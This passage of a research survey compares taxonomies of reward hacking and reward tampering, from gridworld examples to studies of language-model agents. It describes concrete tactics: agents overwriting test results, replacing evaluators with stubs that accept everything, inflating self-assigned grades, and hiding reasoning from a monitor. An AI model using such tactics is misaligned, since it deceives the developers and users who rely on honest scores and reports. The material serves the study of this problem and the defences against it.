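This good result depends partly on the user's location. An agent that is indifferent to changes in its reward function also won't take a detour to have it corrected, and it would step on a setting that lay on its shortest route. Everitt and colleagues accept a version of this trade-off. A TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidents, while a TI-ignoring agent lets the user change it, so the better choice depends on whether protection or correction matters more.

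The claims about these agents rest on three assumptions:

1. The implemented reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can inspect the function and cooperate only with agents whose function they like.
2. It is *uninformative* about how the world will respond to actions. This fails if the user's reaction to a changed reward function would tell the agent something useful.
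3. It is *state-based*, meaning that it scores the state of the world and not the settings themselves. This fails if the function gives points for having a particular reward function later on.

Under all three, a TI-considering agent's only possible instrumental goal for its reward function is to preserve it. Under the first and third, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. The standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper, but it has none if, for example, every state already earns the maximum reward.

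### Tampering with what the reward function sees

Everitt and colleagues model input tampering with variable parameters that describe how the agent's observation depends on the task-relevant features of the world. Some changes to these parameters are harmless, as when a robot turns its head. The agent tampers with its input if it moves the parameters outside the range the designers intended.

In the second grid, the agent sees only four tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special tile. It earns the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

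The definition has to mention features that matter for the task because a camera pointed at a photograph still works perfectly. It shows whatever is in front of it, and only the link between real diamonds and the image has broken. But this makes the definition broad. The simulated hand that hovered between the camera and the object also broke the link between grasping and the image, so it could count as input tampering if the designers' intended range excluded blocked views. The paper is inconsistent about whether tampering can be a kind of gaming. Its introduction says that tampering excludes gaming a reward function, while a later discussion calls input tampering "a specific variety of gaming".

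The tomato-watering grid falls on the boundary between reward gaming and tampering. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as one of nine small test environments. The agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each watered tomato has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that *look* watered. One cell contains a bucket, and an agent that stands there with the bucket over its head sees every tomato as watered. The paper classifies this as a "slightly different form" of reward gaming. The bucket counts as tampering under the 2018 list, since the observation is one of the four parts, and as input tampering under the 2021 definition.

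*AI Safety Gridworlds* also raises a problem that relabelling can't solve. An agent that learns only from reward can't tell the bucket from a sprinkler that really waters all the tomatoes, because both are cells where the reward goes up and stays up. To tell them apart, the agent needs information about the tomatoes that doesn't pass through the bucket.

In the video game Super Mario World, a player can make the game run arbitrary code by performing certain actions. A hypothetical agent could use this bug to give itself a higher score. Leike and colleagues classify this as tampering because it changes the stored score. It also exploits a bug in the environment, and fixing the bug would stop it. Both labels apply because "simulator bug" describes how the agent gets to run its code, while "tampering" describes what the code does. An agent rewarded for finishing the game could use the same bug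 to jump to the ending, which would exploit the environment without changing the scoring process.

### Language models in the gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these environments into text and gave them to four language models without any training on the task. The prompts contained the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves, but not the objective. The *hidden* score measures the true reward and the *observed* score the proxy. These were the results for watering tomatoes:

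| Model | Observed score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Only the bucket can make the observed score exceed the hidden one, so three of the models must have spent some time in it. Qwen3-235B-Instruct apparently spent none. Çağatan and Zhao call the larger gaps "consistent with exploiting the observation channel", and the data don't justify a stronger claim. Nobody had told the models that the tomatoes needed water, so a model could have wandered into the bucket by chance. The models' observed scores were also far below what an agent could earn by staying there.

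In another environment, a grid version of the boat race, the researchers tested whether missing instructions explained the results, but they report no such test for the tomatoes. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9.06 to 21.96. A good hidden score can also be misleading. In a task about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best hidden score because it mistook the tile that switches the agent off for an item to collect.

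Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, these models scored near the minimum and showed no comparable gap between observed and hidden scores. In the boat race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth on one rewarded tile, earning an observed score of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. More exploratory prompts and finer-grained credit for individual steps didn't prevent similar failures in other grids. Çağatan and Zhao didn't train these models on the tomato grid, so the study's strongest evidence is about gaming rather than tampering.

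### Corrupt-reward MDPs

An earlier model leaves aside how the reward went wrong and asks what an agent can learn once it has. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, start from a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard description of an environment with states, actions and rewards. A *corrupt-reward MDP* adds a corruption function $C$. In state $s$ the agent observes

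$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s))$$

where $\dot R$ is the true reward. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function then turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and changes nothing elsewhere. The same model covers the boat in the lagoon, although nothing there interfered with the score.

The paper's no-free-lunch theorem concerns a policy's regret, measured in total true reward. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

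The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, which replaces each true reward $r$ with $1-r$ and changes the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. Suppose the robot spends each of 100 steps either in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, or baking cakes, where it observes 0.5. In one world, the true reward is 0 for the shower and 1 for baking. In the mirror world, it is 1 for the shower and 0 for baking. The robot behaves the same way in both worlds because its observations are identical. If it spends $k$ steps in the shower, its regret is $k$ in the first world and $100-k$ in the mirror world. At least one of these is 50 or more, and no policy can have a regret above 100.

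The theorem allows any corruption, so the observed reward carries no information about the true one. But the paper shows that severe failures remain possible even when at most two states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. Under these assumptions, even an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward can lose almost all the available reward. It settles on the state where the evidence looks best, and in one of the worlds that fit its observations, that state is corrupt. With ten states that might be corrupt, the long-run loss can reach 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1.

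The problem arises because the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation can contradict a corrupt reward. The paper's remedy is *decoupled feedback*, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state, for example from a person's careful evaluation of a described situation. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ different states. With one corrupt state, three observations are enough because at least two of them must be correct. This works for a broken sensor whose errors depend on where the agent is, but not for a supervisor who makes the same mistake everywhere.

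### Is the distinction precise?

Skalse and colleagues point out that the true and corrupted rewards in this model are exactly analogous to the true and proxy rewards in their definition of a hackable pair, which doesn't specify why the two rewards differ. They also argue that a reward function could prohibit all tampering if the state included everything that tampering affects, such as the sensors and the memory. An agent that tampered would then be exploiting a reward function that didn't forbid it, which sounds like gaming. They conclude that the distinction between tampering and gaming is "somewhat imprecise".

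Everitt and colleagues write in their 2021 paper that nobody can determine whether an agent has tampered with its reward function in a standard MDP. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the settings are two tiles that change how much reward later steps earn. Flipping them counts as tampering only because we interpret the tiles as a reward function and because the designers assumed the agent would stay off them. Without that interpretation, flipping both is part of playing the game well.

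Both sides therefore accept that states, actions and rewards alone aren't enough to distinguish tampering from gaming. The distinction also requires a description of the system that identifies which part does the scoring and what the designers assumed about it. This description is imprecise wherever the designers' assumptions are, as with the blocked camera, but it still matters because it exposes a weakness in using the reward to forbid tampering.

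A penalty for tampering is part of the implemented reward function, and tampering can remove it. Suppose the settings in the grid are correct, so the agent gets 1 per step for the diamond. Flipping the rock setting and adding the two rocks would raise this to 3. If the designers impose a one-time penalty of 50 for stepping on a setting, the agent recovers the loss in 25 steps, and tampering gives it a higher total reward on any longer run. A larger penalty would work if the designers knew the length of the run and the highest reward the agent could give itself. If the agent could set its reward to any number, no fixed penalty would be enough. Everitt and colleagues note more generally that the original reward function can't punish the agent once a new one has replaced it.

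Input tampering creates a different obstacle. To penalise fake diamonds, a reward function has to distinguish them from real ones, but it receives only the observations that the agent has corrupted. The reward function that Skalse and colleagues imagine exists mathematically, but designers can't always build a scoring program with access to the full state.

### Different remedies

Leike and colleagues distinguish gaming from tampering because the two may need different solutions. A more accurate reward model would in principle solve gaming. Locking CoastRunners' scoring code would not have changed what the boat did in the lagoon. Tampering bypasses or changes the reward model, so the developer has to protect the software, the hardware and the feedback. For example, better unit tests don't stop an agent from overwriting the test results.

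Protecting the scoring process from tampering doesn't ensure that the score measures what people intended. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a system that isolates the scoring of language-model agents from the agents themselves, and it states explicitly that the system doesn't show that the scoring procedure perfectly captures human intent.

Everitt and colleagues look instead for agents that wouldn't gain from tampering even if they could. Besides the TI-ignoring agent, they describe two that plan for corrections to their reward without resisting them. A *direct learning* agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed intended reward. It gains nothing by corrupting that evidence, and in the rocks-and-diamonds grid it visits the user as soon as possible. But it may want too much evidence and could interrogate the user forcefully to get it. It may also dismiss a correct update if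 its assumptions about the user are wrong. A *counterfactual* agent pursues the reward that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It can ignore a real update that the user wouldn't have made in that imagined case.

One remedy for input tampering, developed from a 2012 proposal by Bill Hibbard, is to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that has taped fake diamonds to its lens can still predict what it would see if it removed them, so it needn't believe there are any extra diamonds. But the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If it interprets some of them wrongly, the agent can game it by getting into those belief states, so this remedy for tampering only works if that gaming problem has been solved.

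These designs are hard to apply to current language models. The analysis covers agents that learn while they act in the environment that computes their reward, and leaves training in separate phases to later work. It also assumes an agent that optimises a known objective, but nobody can inspect a trained language model and tell what objective, if any, it pursues. Developers have so far relied mostly on restricting models' access to the reward channel.

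### Evidence from language models

Carson Denison and colleagues investigated reward tampering in language models in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). Çağatan and Zhao cite it among several studies that found reward hacking by deliberately probing models, often ones that outside researchers could not retrain because they were too large or access to them was restricted. Later studies have used smaller models under controlled conditions or measured how often agents interfere with the scoring of ordinary tasks.

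Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to do a task and then grade their own work between 0 and 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In a second, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In a third, they gave no grades. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews and summarising news articles.

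When its own grades determined its reward, Llama-3.1-8B soon graded its summaries at about 0.95, while their measured accuracy was about 0.05. Without self-grading, accuracy reached about 0.20. The grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so more than half of the inflation may be ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, inflation was only about 0.20. Mistral-7B inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75 percent of the answers right.

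A lemma predicts the inflation. Suppose the agent can always take some action that yields a reward of 1, while honest work yields at most $r<1$ per step. Each step of honest work loses at least $1-r$ in reward, and the agent can never make this up because no later reward exceeds 1. The optimal policy therefore always takes the manipulating action. The lemma assumes that this action remains available forever, so it doesn't cover cases where a developer notices and intervenes.

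Africa and Ting call the result wireheading, but it isn't a clear case of tampering. The models wrote a number in the place provided for it, and the reward function used that number as their reward, as the experimenters had designed it to. The models altered no code, sensor or stored value, so this counts as tampering only if the intended conditions include honest grading. Taking the reward from an outside measure doesn't show whether the problem was tampering or a bad reward function, because it both removes the model's control over the reward and replaces the reward function.

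Coding agents provide clearer cases because their scoring process consists of files they can change. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) separates *forged observations*, where the evaluator accepts a false report of success, from *tampering with acceptance checks*. As an example of the first, an agent's submission can include a file that overwrites the reported result of every test, so the tests run properly but any failures are hidden from the evaluator. In METR's tests, a model instead replaced the evaluator with a stub that accepted every submission. These two cases correspond roughly to input tampering and reward-function tampering.

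In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how often agents tamper with the evaluator when they build machine-learning models and a single test score determines success. Agents tried to change how the evaluator calculated or reported the score in about half of the runs. Locking the evaluator eliminated these attempts but increased the median running time by 25 to 31 percent. The benchmark separately counts leakage, in which an agent uses the held-out test data during training. Locking the evaluator alone wouldn't stop leakage, because an agent can do this without changing the evaluator.

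The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against combining such mechanisms into one rate of reward hacking, and recommends reporting whether agents could inspect the scoring code and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. A tampering rate depends heavily on opportunity, since an agent that can't write to the evaluator will have a rate of zero even if it would have tampered given the chance. A high rate also doesn't show that an agent is pursuing reward, since agents in tests like these usually receive no reward during the run.

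## Comparing the taxonomies on the same cases

Researchers can count the mechanisms of reward hacking separately only if they agree on what the mechanisms are. The published taxonomies variously sort cases by the cause of the fault, the part of the system that the agent exploits, which reward is meant, or what the agent represents. Two researchers using different taxonomies can therefore agree on every fact about a case and still classify it differently.

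### Sorting by cause

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues (2016), lists six sources of reward hacking:

- *Partially observed goals.* The reward depends on what the agent perceives, so a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes.
- *Complicated systems.* The more complex a system is, the more likely it is to contain a bug that leads to reward.
- *Abstract rewards.* A concept such as tidiness may need a learned model, which will score some unusual inputs wrongly.
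- *Goodhart's law.* The amount of bleach a robot uses may be a good measure of how much it cleans, until its reward depends on bleach and it pours the bottle down the drain.
- *Feedback loops.* An advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type makes them more popular still, so a brief burst of clicks can become permanent dominance.
- *Environmental embedding.* Some physical machine has to compute the reward, and an agent that can affect the machine can change the result.

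These are conditions that make hacking possible, and several can hold at once. Amodei and colleagues treat feedback loops as a special case of Goodhart's law.

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, look instead for the step at which the designers' intention was lost. They describe a chain of five specifications. The *ideal* specification is exactly what the designers want. The *model* specification is the best reward that their chosen formalism can express, and the *design* specification is the reward they actually state. The *implementation* specification is the code that runs, including the environment's code. The *revealed* specification is the objective that someone could infer from the agent's behaviour. Each gap in the chain has its own kind of problem, and they match three of the gaps to variants of Goodhart's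 law:

| Gap | Problem | Goodhart variant |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formalism can't express the goal exactly | Regressional |
| Model to design | The designers state a worse reward than they could have | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The agent exploits flaws in the running system, as in tampering | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | The agent fails to pursue the objective robustly | – |

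They place the boat race in the second row. Following the track is a local maximum of the score, so small changes to the route earn fewer points, but circling in the lagoon earns more than any way of racing. Side effects also belong in this row. A robot rewarded only for reaching a door gets the same reward whether or not it breaks a vase on the way.

In the third row, the true objective affects the proxy, but so does another variable, such as the settings of the reward function. The agent raises the proxy by changing that variable and leaves the true objective unchanged.

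The chain is more convincing than the match with Goodhart's variants. When a reward gives longer answers higher scores, padding answers to raise the score is a causal effect. The code works as designed and the fault lies in the stated reward, so causal effects can arise in the second row as well as the third.

### Sorting by what the agent exploits

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts cases by the "locus of exploitation", which has four levels:

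- *Feature level.* The model exaggerates surface traits that go with high scores, such as length, politeness or formatting.
- *Representation level.* The model takes a shortcut past the work itself, for example by guessing an answer and inventing the reasoning.
- *Evaluator level.* The model exploits the blind spots of a reward model or judge, for example with text designed to trigger approval.
- *Environment level.* The model changes the tools, logs, tests or observations through which evaluation takes place.

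The survey explains all four levels with its *Proxy Compression Hypothesis*. What people want from an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends on many features $z$, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator compresses them into one score:

$$e(x,y)=C(z;x,y)$$

The compression $C$ gives some very different answers the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may both pass. Optimisation then pushes the model into these blind spots, which can become permanent as the evaluator and the model adapt to each other.

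Compression alone doesn't favour the worse answer, because a model gains nothing by replacing a valid proof with a fabrication that earns the same score. According to the survey, the blind spots are also easier to reach. Suppose a model writes a valid proof in 10 percent of attempts, a convincing fabrication in 60 percent and an obvious failure in 30 percent. If optimisation removes the failures and keeps the ratio of the other two, fabrications rise to 86 percent and valid proofs to 14 percent. Whether the model has become worse depends on how much worse a fabrication is than an obvious failure.

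The hypothesis also fits tampering poorly. An agent that overwrites the scoring program replaces $C$ instead of exploiting what $C$ leaves out, and it could also overwrite one that left nothing out.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) draws a newer scheme from eleven public datasets totalling 92,761 rows. Its six categories are output style gaming, sycophancy, evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. The boundaries are especially fine for coding agents. Modifying a test is evaluation gaming, patching the program that runs the tests is environment exploitation, and making a grading function always return a pass is reward tampering. In many sandboxes the test file is the grading function, so a single edit could fit at least two of these categories.

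Deception can overlap with the other categories because it is defined by concealment rather than by what the agent exploits. In one example, an agent playing the word game Wordle reads the answer from a file and then invents plausible guesses. If the agent had admitted reading the answer, this would be evaluation gaming.

These fine distinctions may still matter for detection. Quan and colleagues asked language models to classify transcripts as hacking or clean. The four strongest models that covered every source were right 98 to 100 percent of the time on reward tampering, but only 54 to 72 percent on environment exploitation. The second result is uncertain because it comes from at most 43 transcripts.

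### Training rewards and tasks in the prompt

A 2026 forum post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, argues that the term covers two phenomena. In *misspecified-reward exploitation*, training leads a model to earn high reward by a strategy that the developers would have preferred the reward function not to favour. In *task gaming*, a model cheats on a task it was given in a prompt.

Misspecified-reward exploitation violates the developer's intention, while task gaming violates the user's. To identify misspecified-reward exploitation, an observer needs the model, the reward it trained on and the true reward, but the behaviour alone is enough to identify task gaming. For task gaming, the model must have information about some measure of success, such as a set of tests, but it need not have trained on that measure.

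The post gives examples of each without the other. A preference model may reward flattery, or the word "genuinely", more than developers intended. A model that learns to produce more of either exploits a misspecified reward, but it doesn't cheat on any task in its prompt. The same is true of a model that learns to disguise its reasoning because a monitor penalises certain thoughts during training.

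Conversely, researchers have produced task gaming in models trained with perfectly accurate outcome labels, and in models trained on documents about reward hacking. The post also mentions speculation that well-specified training taught frontier models to persist, and that this persistence led them to cheat when they couldn't succeed honestly.

The distinction affects what a study of finished models can show. The post cites a paper that explains specification gaming with examples from training, then demonstrates it with language models that cheat at chess. The models do cheat, but this doesn't show whether a faulty training reward caused the cheating.

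The two phenomena nearly coincide in a *reward seeker*, a model that works out how training assigns reward and values that reward for its own sake. For such a model, training is a task on which it can cheat. It might flatter a rater because it has inferred that flattery is an easy way to get a high score. According to the post, this still isn't quite task gaming, because the model inferred the task instead of being told it. The author knew of no observed reward seekers and argues against terminology that assumes they exist.

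### Sorting by what the agent represents

Two models can submit the same cheat when only one of them can tell that it is a cheat. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied how this ability develops. They divide it into three components:

1. *Correctness self-assessment*: can the model tell whether a solution does the task?
2. *Proxy recognition*: can it predict whether the evaluator will accept the solution?
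3. *Exploit reasoning*: can it identify a way to gain acceptance without doing the task?

The main experiments used reinforcement learning to train the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests that the model's solution passed in a weak set, which the model couldn't see. The model could cheat by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, ending the program early, or adding a configuration file that interferes with the tests. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 80 percent on the weak tests but below 10 percent on a complete set.

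At each stage of training, the researchers asked the model about prewritten solutions, and two other language models scored its replies from 0 to 5 for each component. The researchers also examined the model's written reasoning and internal activity.

The components appeared in order, with self-assessment passing the researchers' threshold at about step 27, proxy recognition at step 47 and exploit reasoning at step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as at least a quarter of solutions being hacks, began at about step 164. Early self-assessment was still limited. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82 percent of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it treated only 14 percent as correct and acknowledged that the output was wrong in 74 percent of cases.

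The combined score, the share of fixed hacks on which the model did well on all three components, also predicted later hacking. Twenty steps later, checkpoints with a hack rate below 5 percent but a high combined score had an average hack rate of 37 percent, while those that had already hacked 15 to 30 percent of the time but had a low score averaged 25 percent. This comparison controls for the current hack rate but apparently not for the training step, so a high score may partly reflect a later checkpoint.

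A further experiment suggests that the score measures an ability that a good code reviewer also needs, rather than a tendency to hack. The researchers took a model that hacked about 40 percent of the time and continued its training on the complete tests. Hacking fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, while the combined score stayed at about 0.73. When the researchers restored the weak tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

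Removing the internal directions associated with all three components cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points, and accuracy on a separate coding measure fell only from 61 to 59 percent. But it also reduced partly correct solutions that passed the weak tests and increased ordinary failures, so Beigi and colleagues don't present it as a remedy without side effects. The study covers only coding tasks with known loopholes.

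The results also complicate the forum post's distinction between misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming. The prompt never mentioned the tests, so the hacking was misspecified-reward exploitation. Yet late in training the model wrote that its answer didn't solve the problem but that the tests would accept it, which resembles task gaming. The model had inferred an evaluator that nobody had described to it, but this doesn't show that it valued reward for its own sake.

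### Six categories and six detectors

Shihab and colleagues ran their six detectors on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five training algorithms. Each detector corresponds to one category in a taxonomy.

| Category | What the detector looks for |
|---|---|
| Specification gaming | An unusual ratio of proxy reward to true reward |
| Reward tampering | Statistical anomalies in the rewards |
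| Proxy optimisation | A falling correlation between proxy and true reward |
| Objective misalignment | Unusual sequences of actions |
| Exploitation patterns | Scores far outside the normal range |
| Wireheading | Unauthorised access to the code that computes reward |

Most of these signs aren't specific to their category. An agent that tampers with its reward may also earn an extreme score through an unusual sequence of actions while its true reward falls. The detector for objective misalignment may also flag behaviour that isn't hacking. One of that category's own examples, a navigation agent that takes inefficient paths, could simply be incompetent. Unusual actions, such as AlphaGo's 37th move, aren't always hacking either.

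Experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and found hacking in 21.3 percent of them, or about 459. Of these, 39.8 percent were specification gaming, 31.2 percent proxy optimisation and 18.7 percent objective misalignment. The remaining 47 or so were tampering, exploitation and wireheading, so the separate accuracy figures for those three categories come from very few cases.

For the remaining 13,091 episodes, the researchers counted an episode as hacking if at least three detectors agreed. They acknowledge that this is circular and report accuracy only for the expert-labelled episodes. The rule also conflicts with the taxonomy, because if each detector recognised only its own category, a pure case of one category would set off only one detector and would not be counted.

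The six detectors overlap heavily in practice and seem to be imperfect tests for one problem more than tests for six different ones. When the researchers removed the specification gaming detector, the share of hacking episodes caught fell only from 81.7 to 79.8 percent, although specification gaming was the largest category.

The January 2026 revision, retitled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, extends the study to language models and uses "proxy optimization" as the name for the general problem. In the original, the term named one of six categories, alongside specification gaming.

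### Eight cases under five schemes

The table applies five of these schemes to the same eight cases. Seven have already appeared, and the eighth is a hypothetical recommender system that earns reward for clicks and gradually changes its users' tastes so that they click more. An asterisk marks a classification that the scheme's own source makes for the case or a close match. The other entries follow from the definitions.

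| Case | Source of the fault (Amodei and colleagues) | Gap (Krakovna and Kumar) | Level exploited (2026 survey) | Reward meant (forum post) | Detector category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Goodhart's law | Model to design* | Feature | Misspecified reward* | Specification gaming* |
| Physics exploit | Complicated systems | Design to implementation | Environment | Misspecified reward | Exploitation patterns* |
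| Hovering hand | Partially observed goals | Design to implementation | Environment* or evaluator | Misspecified reward | Specification gaming or wireheading |
| Sycophancy | Abstract rewards or Goodhart's law | Model to design | Feature* or representation* | Misspecified reward* | Proxy optimisation |
| Tomato watering | Partially observed goals | Design to implementation | Environment | Misspecified reward | Wireheading |
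| Super Mario World | Complicated systems* or environmental embedding | Design to implementation | Environment | Unclear | Tampering or wireheading |
| Rewritten tests | Environmental embedding | Design to implementation | Environment* | Task gaming* | Reward tampering |
| Recommender that changes its users | Feedback loops | Model to design | Evaluator or environment | Misspecified reward | Proxy optimisation |

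The schemes classify the boat race more alike than any other case, since nearly all of them have a class for a reward that worked until an agent optimised it. The survey's closest class is the feature level, because hitting targets is a superficial sign of good racing. The fit is imperfect, since the survey defines that level by linguistic or visual traits, and hitting targets is neither.

The disagreement over the *physics exploit* is about whether the simulator is part of the specification. In Krakovna and Kumar's chain, environment code belongs to the implementation, so a swimmer that propels itself using numerical errors exploits the gap between design and implementation. They associate that gap with tampering, although the swimmer does not alter the scoring. Under the broader usage in Krakovna's later article with other colleagues, the environment is part of the specification, so the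 same behaviour would be specification gaming.

The *hovering hand* and the *tomato bucket* both break the link between the world and what the evaluator sees. The survey lists "camera-angle hacks" at the environment level, but the hand also exploited a judge's blind spot, which is how the survey describes the evaluator level. The hand's level depends on whether the line of sight counts as part of the judge or part of the scene. The bucket is easier to place because the agent wears it and so alters its own observations, with no separate judge involved.

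The survey splits *sycophancy* by depth. Inserting "you're right that" is a feature-level exploit, while building an argument around the user's belief and leaving out the evidence against it is a representation-level one. The causal schemes classify sycophancy by why the reward favoured agreement, and the reason can be the same at either depth. Sycophancy fits two entries in Amodei and colleagues' list, because a learned reward model can misjudge agreement, and agreement can be a good sign of quality until a model optimises for it.

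Suppose an agent playing *Super Mario World* uses a bug to overwrite the stored score, and the game's reward function is exactly right. Neither of the forum post's classes clearly applies, because the developers did not misspecify the reward function and nobody stated a task in a prompt. Amodei and colleagues mention the bug as an example of a complicated system, but environmental embedding describes the result just as well, because the agent changes the memory that holds its reward.

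*Rewritten tests* is the only case classified as task gaming. If the coding agent was trained in an environment where rewriting tests earned reward, the behaviour is also misspecified-reward exploitation. The other taxonomies can be applied without knowing how the model was trained, because they describe the edit itself or the weakness that allowed it.

The *recommender* is the hardest case because its users are part of the environment and also help to define the true reward. Suppose users at first value long articles at 5 and online quarrels at 2, but after a year of quarrels they value articles at 1 and quarrels at 4. The system now serves them well by their new tastes but badly by their original ones. If the designers meant to respect the original tastes, clicks are a misspecified objective. The system may also be tampering with feedback if the designers use surveys to correct the reward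 and it has changed the people who answer them. Someone has to decide which tastes count before any scheme can be used to choose between these classifications.

Beigi and colleagues' scheme has no column because applying it requires information about the agent that is missing for most of these cases. It would also split one row. Their model submitted the same kind of cheat at steps 40 and 140, an object that compares as equal to anything. The model's reasoning treated the cheat as a solution at step 40, but at step 140 it included a statement that the cheat did not solve the problem.

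### Overlap, coverage and remedies

A good taxonomy would put each case in exactly one class, and the class would indicate what to do about it. None of these taxonomies does both for every case.

Krakovna and Kumar's chain covers the most cases, because any difference between what the designers wanted and what the agent appears to pursue must arise in at least one of the gaps between them. However, the last gap also includes ordinary failures of robustness, which aren't reward hacking. The gaps are distinct, but one case can involve several, as when passing a test requires the wrong behaviour and the agent can also edit the test.

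The forum post's two classes are meant to overlap, since a model can learn task gaming from a faulty training reward. Some cases fit neither class. Best-of-$n$ sampling can select a bad answer that a reward model overrates, but it doesn't train the model that wrote the answer, and that model may have no information about how the answer will be scored. Çağatan and Zhao's gridworld experiments involved no training and didn't state the objective, so an untrained language model that stood in the bucket also fitted neither class. A broader definition covering any optimisation against a faulty score would include best-of-$n$ sampling but not the untrained model.

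Five of the eight cases fall at the survey's environment level, but they need different remedies. A more accurate physics simulation would stop the swimmer, a second camera angle would expose the hand, and read-only files would protect the tests. The survey groups its remedies by the three forces in its hypothesis (compression, optimisation and adaptation) rather than by level, so knowing a case's level doesn't directly identify its remedy.

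Krakovna and Kumar's classes are more informative. For a badly designed proxy, the two suggest methods that make the agent follow the reward less literally, such as limiting optimisation or penalising side effects. For tampering, they recommend changing what the reward depends on, so that the agent gains nothing by interfering. That recommendation works for the rewritten tests but not for the physics exploit, which is in the same class but only requires fixing the simulator.

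The forum post is most useful for choosing between changing the training and changing the model's habits. If a faulty training reward causes cheating, developers can make the training environment harder to exploit. If a model cheats despite accurate rewards, changing the rewards won't help, and the post suggests making models less determined to appear successful and more willing to admit defeat. Classifying a case as task gaming doesn't settle which remedy to use, because developers have to investigate the training to find out where the gaming came from.

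Sorting cases by what the agent represents is mainly useful for oversight. If a model knows that its solution is a cheat, questioning it or reading its reasoning may reveal the cheat. Beigi and colleagues found that direct questions revealed more than reading the reasoning. If the model mistakes the cheat for a solution, someone has to check the solution independently.

### Do exploits escalate with capability?

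*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* presents its four levels as a progression in which models first exploit surface features, then learn shortcuts, then manipulate the judge, and eventually interfere with the environment. The survey illustrates each level with separate examples. These show that every level occurs, but not that models pass through the levels in order as they become more capable. Quan and colleagues also arrange their categories roughly from surface tricks to manipulation and concealment, but they warn that the order is not a scale of severity.

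Older cases are evidence against the levels appearing in a fixed order. The robot hand had no model of its judge, yet its trick belongs at the survey's highest level. Sims's swimming creatures, which exploited their simulator, were far simpler than a chatbot that pads its answers. Lower-level hacking doesn't fade as models become more capable, either. The survey cites evidence that larger language models are more sycophantic, because they are better at inferring what the user believes.

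Access can determine which exploit an agent uses. Beigi and colleagues made seven copies of one partly trained model and, for three of them, blocked two of the three known ways to cheat. In each, the remaining method soon accounted for 85 to 91 percent of hacks. The copies started with identical capabilities, so the difference came from what the tests still rewarded. Similarly, Thaman prevented most exploits by hardening the sandbox, without changing the models.

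Some evidence does support a link with capability. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulator, larger networks abruptly switched to parking cars on the ramp, although this was a new way to exploit the same reward and not a move to a higher level. Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that ran from flattery to more serious cheating, and found that some then tampered with their reward. This shows that one kind of cheating can lead to another, but the researchers had chosen the order of the tasks. Beigi and colleagues' model progressed during training from mistaking a cheat for a solution to recognising it as a cheat, but it still attacked the same part of the system.

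It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that more capable agents can find and carry out more kinds of exploit, especially with more access. For example, an agent can't rewrite a test unless it can edit files. The survey's stronger claim about order remains largely an assumption. To test it, researchers could place models of different sizes in the same environment, where exploits at all four levels were available and earned equal reward, and record which ones each model used.
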